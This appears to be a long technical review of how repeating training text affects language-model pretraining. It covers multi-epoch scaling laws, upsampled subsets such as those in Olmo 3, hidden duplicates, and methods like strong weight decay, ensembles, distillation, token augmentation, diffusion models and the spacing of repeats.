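The two 2026 studies looked at different stages of the problem. With 500 million unique tokens, the Cornell tests used four and eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong put the limit. The best models in the Cornell tests had between 0.7 and 3.6 tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's grid started at 5. A developer with modest compute should probably increase model size and epochs together. Once repetition starts to hurt, training a much larger model for fewer epochs can still improve results somewhat.

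Making the model larger can also eventually stop helping. With ordinary settings, Lovelace and colleagues trained a 5B model for two epochs on 500 million unique tokens, using 50% more compute than they had for the 2.2B model. Its perplexity was 18.16, worse than the smaller model's 17.73. With 250 million unique tokens, a 3B model did slightly worse than a 700M model that used half the compute. Stronger weight decay allowed further gains in both cases, so the limit depends on the training method as well as the text. Repeating the same passage many times in a row is also far worse than spacing the repeats out.

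In the last table, the compute at the limit is close to 10 × U² operations in each case. If that relation held at full scale, one trillion unique tokens would support useful training up to about 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B used. Using all of Llama's compute productively would take about 2 trillion unique tokens, and Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion would be enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations. These estimates extrapolate a thousandfold in text and a millionfold in compute. The multiplier also fell from 10.4 to 8.9 as the text grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens, so the real limit may be lower unless better training methods raise it. As a rough guide, the relation suggests that a strictly filtered dataset of one trillion tokens is too small for the largest dense runs, while a looser one of several trillion is adequate for most of them.

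### Whether larger datasets can be repeated more

Because z falls as unique text increases, a model of fixed size should tolerate more epochs on a larger dataset. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, derived a similar result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. This problem is simple enough that they could calculate the error exactly.

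Suppose a model makes K passes over n noisy examples at a constant learning rate. With the best learning rate, its error above the unavoidable minimum is proportional to log(Kn)/(Kn) while K is small, so two passes over n examples are as good as one pass over 2n. But noise in the examples keeps this error above a floor proportional to 1/n, however many passes the model makes. After one pass the error is about log n times that floor, so repetition can reduce it by at most about that factor. The factor grows with n, so the model can benefit from more passes over a larger dataset. If a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in natural text, the factor can grow faster, as a power of n.

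The logarithm comes partly from the constant learning rate. If the rate falls during training, as it does in most real runs, a single pass gets within a constant factor of the floor, and the theory no longer guarantees that larger datasets tolerate more repetition.

Yan and colleagues therefore tested language models as well. They trained a model of about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on samples of DCLM holding 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. For each sample, they recorded the epoch at which repeated training became worth less than 75% of the same amount of fresh text. That point came only about two epochs later for every tenfold increase in text, or about five epochs later when they lowered the learning rate at the end of the runs. The experiment covers one model size and a small range of data, but its results are consistent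 with the direction that z implies.

The fit of Qin and colleagues, in which the constant r of the 2023 formula varies with the model and the data, points the other way:

r = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

K is a fitted constant, and a higher r means that repeats keep their value for longer. When we multiply out the terms, the two powers of N almost cancel, leaving r proportional to U^−0.42. The fit therefore implies that r is about 60% lower for a dataset ten times larger and hardly depends on model size. That contradicts both the regression result and the experiment with eight models on the same one billion tokens, in which model size made a very large difference.

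Qin and colleagues' fit used 341 runs and over 250,000 GPU-hours, and a version with constant r predicted left-out runs about 40% less accurately. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes, it predicted losses for models up to twenty times larger with a typical error of about 8%. This is good for a forecast over that range, but the gap between four epochs and fresh text in Muennighoff's largest model was only 0.5%, so errors much smaller than 8% can reverse an estimated trend in the value of repeated text.

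Their constants imply that four passes over 44 billion tokens gave the same 8.7B model the equivalent of about 119 billion fresh tokens, but the measured loss corresponds to about 150 billion. The fit therefore underestimates the value of repetition in the only large model available for comparison.

Different weight decay settings may explain part of the conflict. Qin and colleagues raised weight decay to as much as 16 times the usual strength, which probably helped the runs with the least text most, while Yan and colleagues kept it at the usual strength. But Yan and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, worked out the value of a repeat from measured losses, so the case that larger datasets tolerate more repetition looks stronger. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with weight decay tuned in every run and the value of repeats measured directly.

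A separate result from Qin and colleagues supports the use of held-out loss in these studies. They compared loss with benchmark performance for models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and all the points fell on a single curve, so at a given held-out loss, a model that had repeated its text did as well as one that had not. The models had at most 600 million parameters, too few to solve the mathematics and coding problems, so the researchers scored those by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is unknown whether the same curve holds for the reasoning abilities of large models.

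### Total or active parameters

All of these laws come from dense models. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, and for these it is unclear whether z should be calculated from total or active parameters.

Whether z is computed from total or active parameters can determine whether repetition is predicted to be very harmful or nearly harmless. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 filled the same token budget by reading one trillion unique tokens 14.8 times, z would be 9.3 using its 671 billion total parameters and 0.5 using its 37 billion active ones. Chai and Xiong's law then predicts excess losses of 0.22 and 0.01 bits per byte, respectively.

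A mixture-of-experts model may be able to memorise as much as a dense model of the same total size, because total parameters determine how much a model can store. But each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens, and a passage can change only the experts that process it, which may limit how much the model memorises. Developers of mixture-of-experts models who plan to repeat their text heavily would need to measure the harm on smaller models of the same design.

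## Repeating only part of the data: upsampled subsets and hidden duplicates

The laws that predict harm from repetition mostly describe runs that repeat every part of a corpus equally often, but large runs rarely do this. Developers train a model on mathematics, code and the best web pages several times, use much of the ordinary web text once, and leave out the rest. Copies missed by deduplication add unplanned repeats. The average number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on which text repeats and how often.

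### Repeat rates in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published enough information to work out the repeat rates for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists how many tokens the team had from each source and how many went into the main pretraining mix. Dividing the second number by the first gives the average number of passes over each source.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average passes |
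|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8,140B | 4,510B | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972B | 805B | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137B | 409B | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4B | 50.8B | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7B | 2.5B | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The team had 9.3 trillion tokens for a mix of 5.9 trillion, so it repeated code and mathematics by choice. It also repeated some web pages many times, which the average for web pages doesn't show. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and gave the better levels more copies, up to seven. In one published example, the bottom 40% of pages get no copies and the top 5% get seven. When the team had to pick 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% several times and using the next best pages once worked better than using the best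 quarter once.

To set the proportions of the sources, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the mixture. Each small model saw only 3 billion tokens, fewer than even the Wikipedia source contains, so the team could learn which subjects help but almost nothing about the effects of repetition. They therefore added a rule that no source should repeat more than about four to seven times.

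The team removed copies before adding any back. Exact matching discarded 67% of the web documents, and a search for near-copies discarded 23% of what remained. The second search ran separately within each of 32 shards, so it may have missed near-copies that were in different shards.

### A small pool repeated many times

In the best-known warning about partial repetition, Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2022) drew a tenth of each model's training tokens from a small repeated subset. Held-out loss rose, most of all at an intermediate number of repeats. They described the damage as a loss of effective parameters, meaning the model performed like a smaller one. They also linked it to weaker induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. But they trained every model size on the same number of tokens, which was far too many for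 the small models and too few for the large ones.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, redid the experiment with token budgets proportional to model size. They trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter of educational web text. Nine-tenths of the tokens were fresh, and one-tenth came from a repeated pool whose copies were scattered at random through the run. They varied only how concentrated the repeats were. For example, the repeated tenth could be 1% of the corpus shown ten times or 0.01% shown a thousand times.

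Loss was highest in between, at 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a matching run without repeats. For the 34M model, the worst case was a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. For the 344M model, it was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. Across all the sizes, the most harmful repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

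A loss increase of a few percent can mean a lot of wasted compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their fresh-text runs and used it to estimate how much compute a fresh-text run would need to match the loss of a run with repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the law predicts a loss of about 2.93 nats for the 344M model, of which 2.37 is the floor. The worst repeated run ended about 0.08 nats higher. That is under 3% of the total loss but 13% of the part above the floor, and a fresh-text run reaches the same loss with 67% of the compute. The worst-case waste was 19% for the smallest model and 33% for the largest.

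A third is much more than the tenth of the compute that the run spent on repeated text. Useless repeats would have wasted only about 10%, so these must also have undone some of what the model learned from the other text. The percentages are approximate, because the team fitted the three constants of its scaling law to only six runs. The peak at intermediate counts is more reliable.

The team reproduced the peak in linear regression, using a model that lacks some of the inputs that affect the answer. With many different examples, the errors from the missing inputs tend to cancel out. Copies of one example all carry the same error, so r copies give the example r times the weight but r² times the noise variance. A few copies do little harm. If a tiny pool is repeated many times, the model can fit those examples exactly without distorting much else. The damage is greatest when the pool has enough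 weight to matter but is too large to fit this way.

Planned upsampling of large sources looks fairly safe, even though the fitted formula puts the worst repeat count for a 7B model at about eight, close to Olmo 3's limit of seven. That formula comes from models a twentieth of the size, and above roughly 60 billion parameters it gives meaningless counts below one. Olmo 3's repeated pool is also far larger than the one Chudnovsky's fit predicts to be most harmful for a 7B model. Its code, mathematics and arXiv papers total 190 billion tokens, compared with about a billion. Muennighoff's 8.7B model, which lost little from four passes over its whole corpus, is better evidence at this scale. A licence text or press release that survives deduplication in thousands of copies is closer to what Chudnovsky tested.

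### Comparing repeats with fresh text of the same kind

Chai and Xiong tested gentler repetition, of up to 32 passes. In their main study of partial repetition, they trained a 45M model on 805 million tokens of web text, code or books. They drew a share f of the tokens from a subset that the model saw R times, and the rest from fresh text of the same source. None of the nine combinations of f and R did better than fresh text on any of the three sources. The excess loss followed

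excess loss ∝ f^1.63 × z^0.53

where z is the extra passes per unique token per parameter, as in their law for whole-corpus repetition, but calculated for the repeated subset alone. At a given z, doubling the repeated share roughly triples the cost. In practice, a developer who doubles the share at a fixed number of passes also doubles the size of the subset, which halves z. The cost then grows only as f^1.1, or nearly in proportion to the share. Scaling down the whole-corpus law by the repeated share would overstate the measured costs about fourfold.

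Loss is higher when the repeats are concentrated in a smaller subset. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same budget and the same number of unique tokens. One drew half of its tokens from a subset seen twice, and the other drew a third from a subset seen four times. The second run's loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher on average, and it was higher in all 18 paired comparisons. The difference is small, but it favors repeating many good documents twice over repeating a few four times.

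Moderate upsampling did little harm. At 20 tokens per parameter, showing the model half of its text twice raised loss by at most about 0.004 bits per byte at any size from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Showing it half of the text eight times raised loss for web text by 0.032 at the smallest size and 0.022 at the largest.

Code tolerates heavy repetition less well than prose does. When Chai and Xiong trained a 59M-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, the loss on code after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Performance generally degraded faster on text with lower entropy, meaning more predictable tokens. Developers often upsample code, but performance on all seven sources improved through at least four epochs, so Olmo 3's three passes seem reasonable.

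### How often to repeat a scarce subject

Fresh text of the same kind is often not an option. A developer who wants a model to know Basque may already have all the usable Basque text there is, so the choice is between another pass over it and more English. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this choice in more than 2,000 runs at Apple, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a small target set, such as German or mathematical text, into plentiful general text and measured the loss on the target subject. The number of passes over the target set is

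r = h × D / U

where h is the target's share of the run, D the token budget and U the number of unique target tokens.

The best r rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, far above the four epochs usually recommended for a whole corpus. Fresh general text seems to limit overfitting while the model repeats the scarce text. The high r is compatible with Chai and Xiong's finding that fresh text always works better than repeated text, because here the fresh text that could replace a repeat is about something else.

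Sedova and colleagues turned the results into a law for the target loss:

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

D_eff is the effective data, in which general tokens count in full and target tokens lose value with repetition, as in the 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, at a rate set by r₁. The constant τ is how many general tokens a target token is worth on first reading, and γ is a penalty on giving the target a large share. Without the penalty, the developer should repeat the target text until another reading is worth no more than a fresh general token, which happens at r = 1 + r₁ × ln τ passes. With τ at 10 and r₁ at 8, values chosen only for illustration, that is about 19 passes, and the penalty lowers the number.

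The law is only a rough guide. Following it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in the experiments, although a formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%. The law is imprecise partly because Sedova's team estimated the best counts from snapshots taken during longer runs. Chai and Xiong found that such snapshots can give the wrong ranking of mixtures, because overfitting can show up late, as the learning rate falls.

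In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained a separate, complete run for every repeat count. Their 100 million tokens of target text supplied 80% of each run. With mathematical text and a 520M-parameter model, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than sixteen in all twelve paired comparisons, at half the compute. Four passes were worse than eight. At the same model size, the best count they tested was eight for medical text and twelve for court decisions.

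Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of Basque, which Muennighoff and colleagues give as a realistic amount, and wants to train a 500M-parameter model on 50 billion tokens.

| Passes over the Basque text | Basque tokens processed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1B | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.8B | 1.6% |
| 12 | 1.2B | 2.4% |
| 20 | 2.0B | 4.0% |

Sedova's closest case is a 539M model with 50 million tokens of German, where the best share of German in the training tokens was 1.9%, or about 20 passes. Wang and Kanamori's closest cases suggest 8 to 12 passes, but the target text made up most of their runs, so there was much less general text to limit overfitting. Twelve passes is a sensible starting point, and the exact number matters little, because Sedova's team found that a wide range of counts did almost as well as the best.

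The developer can use small models to narrow the choice of repeat count. Wang and Kanamori trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters at seven repeat counts, fitted how each count's disadvantage changed with model size, and kept the three most promising counts for the large model. For both medical and legal text, these three included the best count at 200 and 520 million parameters. For the 520M model, the procedure takes about a third of the compute needed to test all seven counts at full size.

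Using the 80M model's best number of passes at 520M raised the loss by 0.85 nats on medical text and 2.5 nats on legal text. Wang and Kanamori's simplest formula implies that the best number of passes falls as the −2/3 power of model size, so twelve passes for the 500M model would become about two for an 8B model with the same Basque text. This decline is probably too steep, because at 520M the formula gives five passes for medical text and six for legal text, while the best measured counts were eight and twelve.

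### Trading quality against repetition

With web text, a developer can also loosen the quality filter instead of repeating the same text more often. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of a web collection as target sets. The top 5% was best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% was best after that. At 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

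Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to predict the best balance directly. They removed near-copies from a web collection, ranked what was left by quality and divided it into six groups, numbered 0 (the top 5%) to 5 (the bottom 20%). The information that a model gains from group d is

I_d = f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

where M_d is the number of unique tokens used from the group, R_d the number of passes over them and K the token budget. The density f_d measures how much a token of that quality is worth. In the fit it falls by 60% from each group to the next, so a token from the top 5% counts for about 2.5 tokens from the next 15%. The rate λ rises with model size, which means that larger models take in a text's information in fewer passes. The predicted loss depends only on the sum of I_d over the groups.

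Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to search for the best mixtures. The next table converts some of their results into passes, assuming a source of 500 billion unique tokens.

| Model | Token budget | Passes over top 5% | Passes over next 15% | Passes over next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 300B | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 1.2B | 1,000B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
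| 7B | 300B | 6.6 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 1,000B | 15.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

Larger models and longer runs should use a wider range of text. According to the law, a 7B model in a trillion-token run should still make sixteen passes over the best pages, more than twice Olmo 3's limit. The team did not train that configuration, but in its test on a 2.5B model, a recommended mixture gave a lower loss than the standard mixtures.

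Across new mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters, the law predicted the loss with an average error of 0.15%. But the loss changes only as the −0.044 power of the information, so a 0.15% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 3% in information, and the largest error, 0.96%, corresponds to more than 20%. This makes ranking similar mixtures harder than predicting their losses. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2B model, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.76. Like the 2023 formula, the law can't represent damage from repetition, so the sixteen-pass advice needs testing before anyone relies on it.

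### When different wording counts as a repeat

All these laws need a count of unique tokens, which developers get by comparing the wording of documents. An article and its German translation share almost no wording, so both count as unique. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a sufficiently capable model may learn much the same thing from both.

They took 1,000 web texts and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. In small models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language or capital letters, so the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the gradients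 of a text and its translation became more similar.

Kazdan and colleagues describe this with a quantity ρ between 0 and 1, the part of a text's gradient that depends on its meaning rather than its wording. If a corpus contains K distinct meanings, it has at most about K/ρ effectively independent documents, however many versions the developer collects. With a billion meanings, the limit is 10 billion documents for a model with a ρ of 0.1 and 2 billion for a more capable model with a ρ of 0.5. The corpus is effectively smaller for the more capable model, so a value of z calculated from the ordinary token count may understate the harm from repetition.

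Larger corpora also contain more texts with nearly the same meaning. The team used a small language model to place 192 million deduplicated educational web pages in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then measured each page's distance to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The distance shrank slowly and predictably as the sample grew to about a million pages, but much faster beyond about 10 million. In a collection of machine-written text, the distance began to shrink faster at a sample size about ten times smaller.

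The evidence that this overlap harms a model is indirect. The team couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise translations, so it used exact copies instead, drawing text at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Among models of up to 344 million parameters, small pools harmed the larger ones more. Exact copies are a worst case, as the team acknowledges, because a translation also teaches a model how another language expresses the same idea.

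A developer could still use nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how many distinct documents a corpus effectively holds. In the team's experiments, a loss formula had an average error of 0.90% with this estimate, compared with 0.77% with the true pool size. But those pools contained exact copies, which are easy to recognise. To detect texts that share only their meaning, the developer would first have to calibrate the method on known pairs, such as translations.

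## Training methods that get more from a fixed corpus

The harm from repetition depends on the training method as well as the token counts. Standard training settings come mostly from runs that used each text once, where overfitting is rare. Researchers have since tested settings suited to heavy repetition, most of which either reduce how much the model memorises or change the task slightly on each pass.

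### Stronger weight decay

In the common form of weight decay, each training step multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds the update learned from the text. At the usual λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that the text no longer reinforces takes about 6,900 steps to halve. With λ at 3.2, it takes about 220. Patterns that occur throughout the corpus presumably survive because almost every batch reinforces them, whereas a memorised detail from one document is reinforced only once per epoch.

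Kim and colleagues tested what stronger decay is worth when text is fixed and compute is not. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of DCLM. At the usual weight decay, the 1.4B model did worse than the 600M model, even with the best epoch count and learning rate for each. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best λ was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual value, with 8 to 16 epochs. The loss now fell steadily with model size:

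L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. The best loss at the usual weight decay was 3.75. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, the loss for an infinitely large model, and 2.09 times as much to match the 1.4B model that the team trained.

Lovelace and colleagues trained the same grid of models with weight decay λ at 0.1 and at 1.0. The higher value cut their overfitting penalty P by about 70%, but it raised the loss of one-epoch runs at every compute budget. Strong decay therefore helps only when a run repeats its text enough for the smaller penalty to outweigh the higher starting loss. Their law put the crossover at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 250 million unique tokens and about 10¹⁹ for 500 million. They then trained the configuration that the law recommended at each setting. The table gives model size, epochs and held-out perplexity.

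| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350M, 6 epochs: 23.38 | 350M, 6 epochs: 22.93 |
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.91 | 550M, 6 epochs: 21.66 |
| 250M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3B, 2 epochs: 23.13 | 1B, 6 epochs: 20.34 |
| 500M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.52 | 830M, 4 epochs: 18.75 |
| 500M | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5B, 2 epochs: 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 epochs: 16.63 |

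With 250 million tokens and the usual weight decay, more than tripling the compute hardly improved the model. With strong decay, the extra compute helped, and at 10¹⁹ operations the loss was 0.13 nats lower than with the usual decay. Weight decay takes no extra compute per step, so past the crossover, strong decay gives a better model for the same compute.

Both crossovers occur at a z of roughly 5 to 7, where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A 405B model that reads one trillion tokens fifteen times has a z in about that range, while an 8B model on the same schedule has a far lower one. Nobody has tested whether the crossover depends only on z, but if it does, strong weight decay would about break even for the large model and slightly hurt the small one. This is consistent with one larger experiment, in which Fang's group got better benchmark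 scores by doubling the weight decay of a 12.6B model on a ten-pass run with a z of about 4.5. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay in their main experiments, so their law probably overstates the harm from repetition to a large model with well-tuned settings.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300M-parameter models had a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. As they added models, the loss approached a limit of 3.34.

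The best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay made the individual models overfit more, but lowered the limit to 3.27. The team suspects that overfitted members learn more varied things from the text. This agrees with an earlier theory that several features of the data are each enough for a good prediction, and that a single model tends to learn only one of them while separate models learn different ones.

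Extrapolating to infinitely many ensemble members of infinite size gave an estimated loss of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That estimate relies on one extrapolation built on another. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text. The same extrapolation gave gains of more than fivefold at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, so the benefit persisted over an eightfold range of corpus sizes.

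Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this by training one model on the output of others. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300M models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300M model from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single 300M model. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and takes an eighth of the compute to run.

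More surprisingly, text from a single 300M model also helped. This teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so its text could not contain new facts. Yet a new model of the same size, trained on that text and the original tokens, reached a loss of about 3.43, better than the teacher's. One explanation is that the new model combines what it learns from its own random start with what the teacher learned, much like an ensemble of two models.

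The team also tested these methods by further training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73-billion-token collection scored 39.2%. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure overstates the gain because the 4-billion-token runs also used a smaller batch size, which alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run did not get that improvement. A single model trained on repeated passes over the 4 billion tokens scored 35.8%, below the model trained on the full collection. Stronger weight decay gave no benefit here.

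### Changing the text at each pass

Repeated text becomes less repetitive if the software alters it slightly on each pass. The method that takes the least computation is to split the text into tokens differently. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging frequent pairs of characters and word pieces. If it skips some merges at random, "training" might be one token on the first pass and "train" plus "ing" on the next.

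Chai and Xiong tested random tokenization on a 45M-parameter model, with a 5% chance of skipping each merge. Compared with ordinary tokenization, it raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte for one epoch and 0.010 for four, but lowered it by 0.022 for eight and 0.154 for sixteen. Between four and sixteen epochs, the loss rose by 0.218 with ordinary tokenization and by only 0.054 with random tokenization. Returning to ordinary tokenization for the last fifth of training helped short runs but hurt the sixteen-epoch run. Random tokenization splits text into more tokens, so each pass takes slightly more compute. Since few developers repeat a whole corpus eight times, the method would mainly be useful for languages or subjects with little text.

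Other methods change what the model reads or predicts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several by training a 150M-parameter model on 75 million tokens of web text. They applied the changes only in training and measured the loss on ordinary text read left to right.

| Training method | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch of lowest loss |
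|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.015 | 16 |
| Reorder half the passages so the model fills in a missing middle | 3.947 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Read half the passages from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token two to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| 5% random replacement, right-to-left reading and predicting ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

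Replacing tokens worked better than hiding them. The team thinks this is because the model has to work out from context which tokens are wrong, whereas a hidden token is obvious. Predicting further ahead helped only when the model still predicted the next token in most passages (about 64% in the best version). When it predicted each of the next five positions equally often, the loss was no better than in ordinary training.

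Some methods interfered with each other when combined. Replacing 15% of the tokens and also predicting ahead gave 3.995, almost no gain, probably because the wrong tokens damaged the context that the harder prediction relied on. With 5% replacement, combining all three methods gave the best result.

Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value and far below what Kim's group found best for small corpora. Some of the gain may therefore only compensate for a weakly regularized baseline. The benchmark evidence is also thin. The best combination raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 42.9%, but predicting ahead on its own reached 43.3% despite a higher loss.

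### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a passage repeats the same prediction tasks. A diffusion language model gets different tasks on each pass. In the masked version, the training software picks a random masking rate for each passage, hides roughly that share of its tokens, and trains the model to recover them from the visible text on both sides. A passage of L tokens has only L beginnings to predict from but 2^L possible maskings, so the model almost never gets the same task twice. To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps.

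This is inefficient when the model sees the text only once, because on average only half of the tokens are hidden and give the model something to learn from. Earlier single-pass studies found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times the compute of ordinary models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues tested whether diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when the text is repeated. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models reached their lowest loss at 50 epochs, and the diffusion models reached a lower one at 500. In the 2023 formula for effective data, r was about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary models.

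In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used larger corpora, training 1B-parameter models for 96 billion tokens, of which 0.5 to 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion, so they claim a threefold gain in data efficiency. At the larger corpus sizes, the diffusion models had not overtaken the ordinary ones by the end of the run. Their largest test trained two 1.7B-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The diffusion model took the lead early on one family of coding tests and only near the end on another.

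Both teams used the usual hyperparameters, including a weight decay of 0.1, which is too weak for ordinary models on small corpora. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained 0.6B-parameter models for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six benchmarks and the ordinary model 46.8%. Randomly hiding input tokens raised the ordinary model's score to 48.0%, so nearly all of diffusion's gain came from the masking. Raising the ordinary model's weight decay to 0.5 gave 50.0%, and 10% dropout gave 51.3%.

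Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing losses in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Training 257M-parameter models on 100 million tokens at the usual weight decay, they reproduced diffusion's lead, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. Strong weight decay removed most of that advantage, as the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The difference of 0.06 doesn't show that diffusion is worse, because the diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, and the team had tuned the weight decay for the ordinary model.

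Ni and colleagues had addressed part of this criticism. They trained ordinary 1B models on 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs, hiding 10% to 90% of the input tokens in some runs and using dropout at the same rates in others. Both methods helped, but neither matched diffusion, which was still improving when the ordinary models had levelled off. They also argue that held-out loss exaggerates the harm that repetition does to ordinary models. In one of their runs on repeated data, the loss rose because the model had become overconfident in general, even though it kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

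This defence is incomplete because Ni's team did not try stronger weight decay. It also conflicts with Gao's result for dropout, perhaps because Gao's models had five unique tokens per parameter and Ni's had one. The best remaining evidence for diffusion is a 1B-parameter diffusion model that read the same 1 billion tokens 480 times and scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 41% for an ordinary model. Nobody has repeated that comparison using an ordinary model with well-tuned weight decay. In an earlier post, Ni (2025) wrote that methodological problems in the Prabhudesai study could lead to flawed conclusions, although both teams found that diffusion does better when text is scarce.

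Xu and colleagues also applied the useful part of diffusion, hiding tokens, to ordinary models. At each step, the model trains on the normal passage and on a copy with some tokens hidden, predicting the next token in both. Compared with strong weight decay alone, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for a 72M model and 0.03 for a 1.4B model. For corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, the team estimates that the gain matches that of training on about 1.3 times as much text. The effect on abilities is less clear, because the largest improvement was on a yes-or-no reading test where accuracy rose from 45% to 55% and guessing gives 50%.

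### Spacing the repeats

The order of the repeats can matter more than any of these alterations. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, presenting the same text the same number of times in three different orders. In the first, the model went through the whole corpus before starting again. In the second, it did the same, but the shards were shuffled before each epoch. In the third, it saw each shard several times in a row before moving to the next.

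Replaying each shard several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.3 nats per token, compared with going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it. Shuffling the shards changed the loss by less than 0.01. So a developer who wants extra copies of good documents should spread them through the run, but their exact order matters little.

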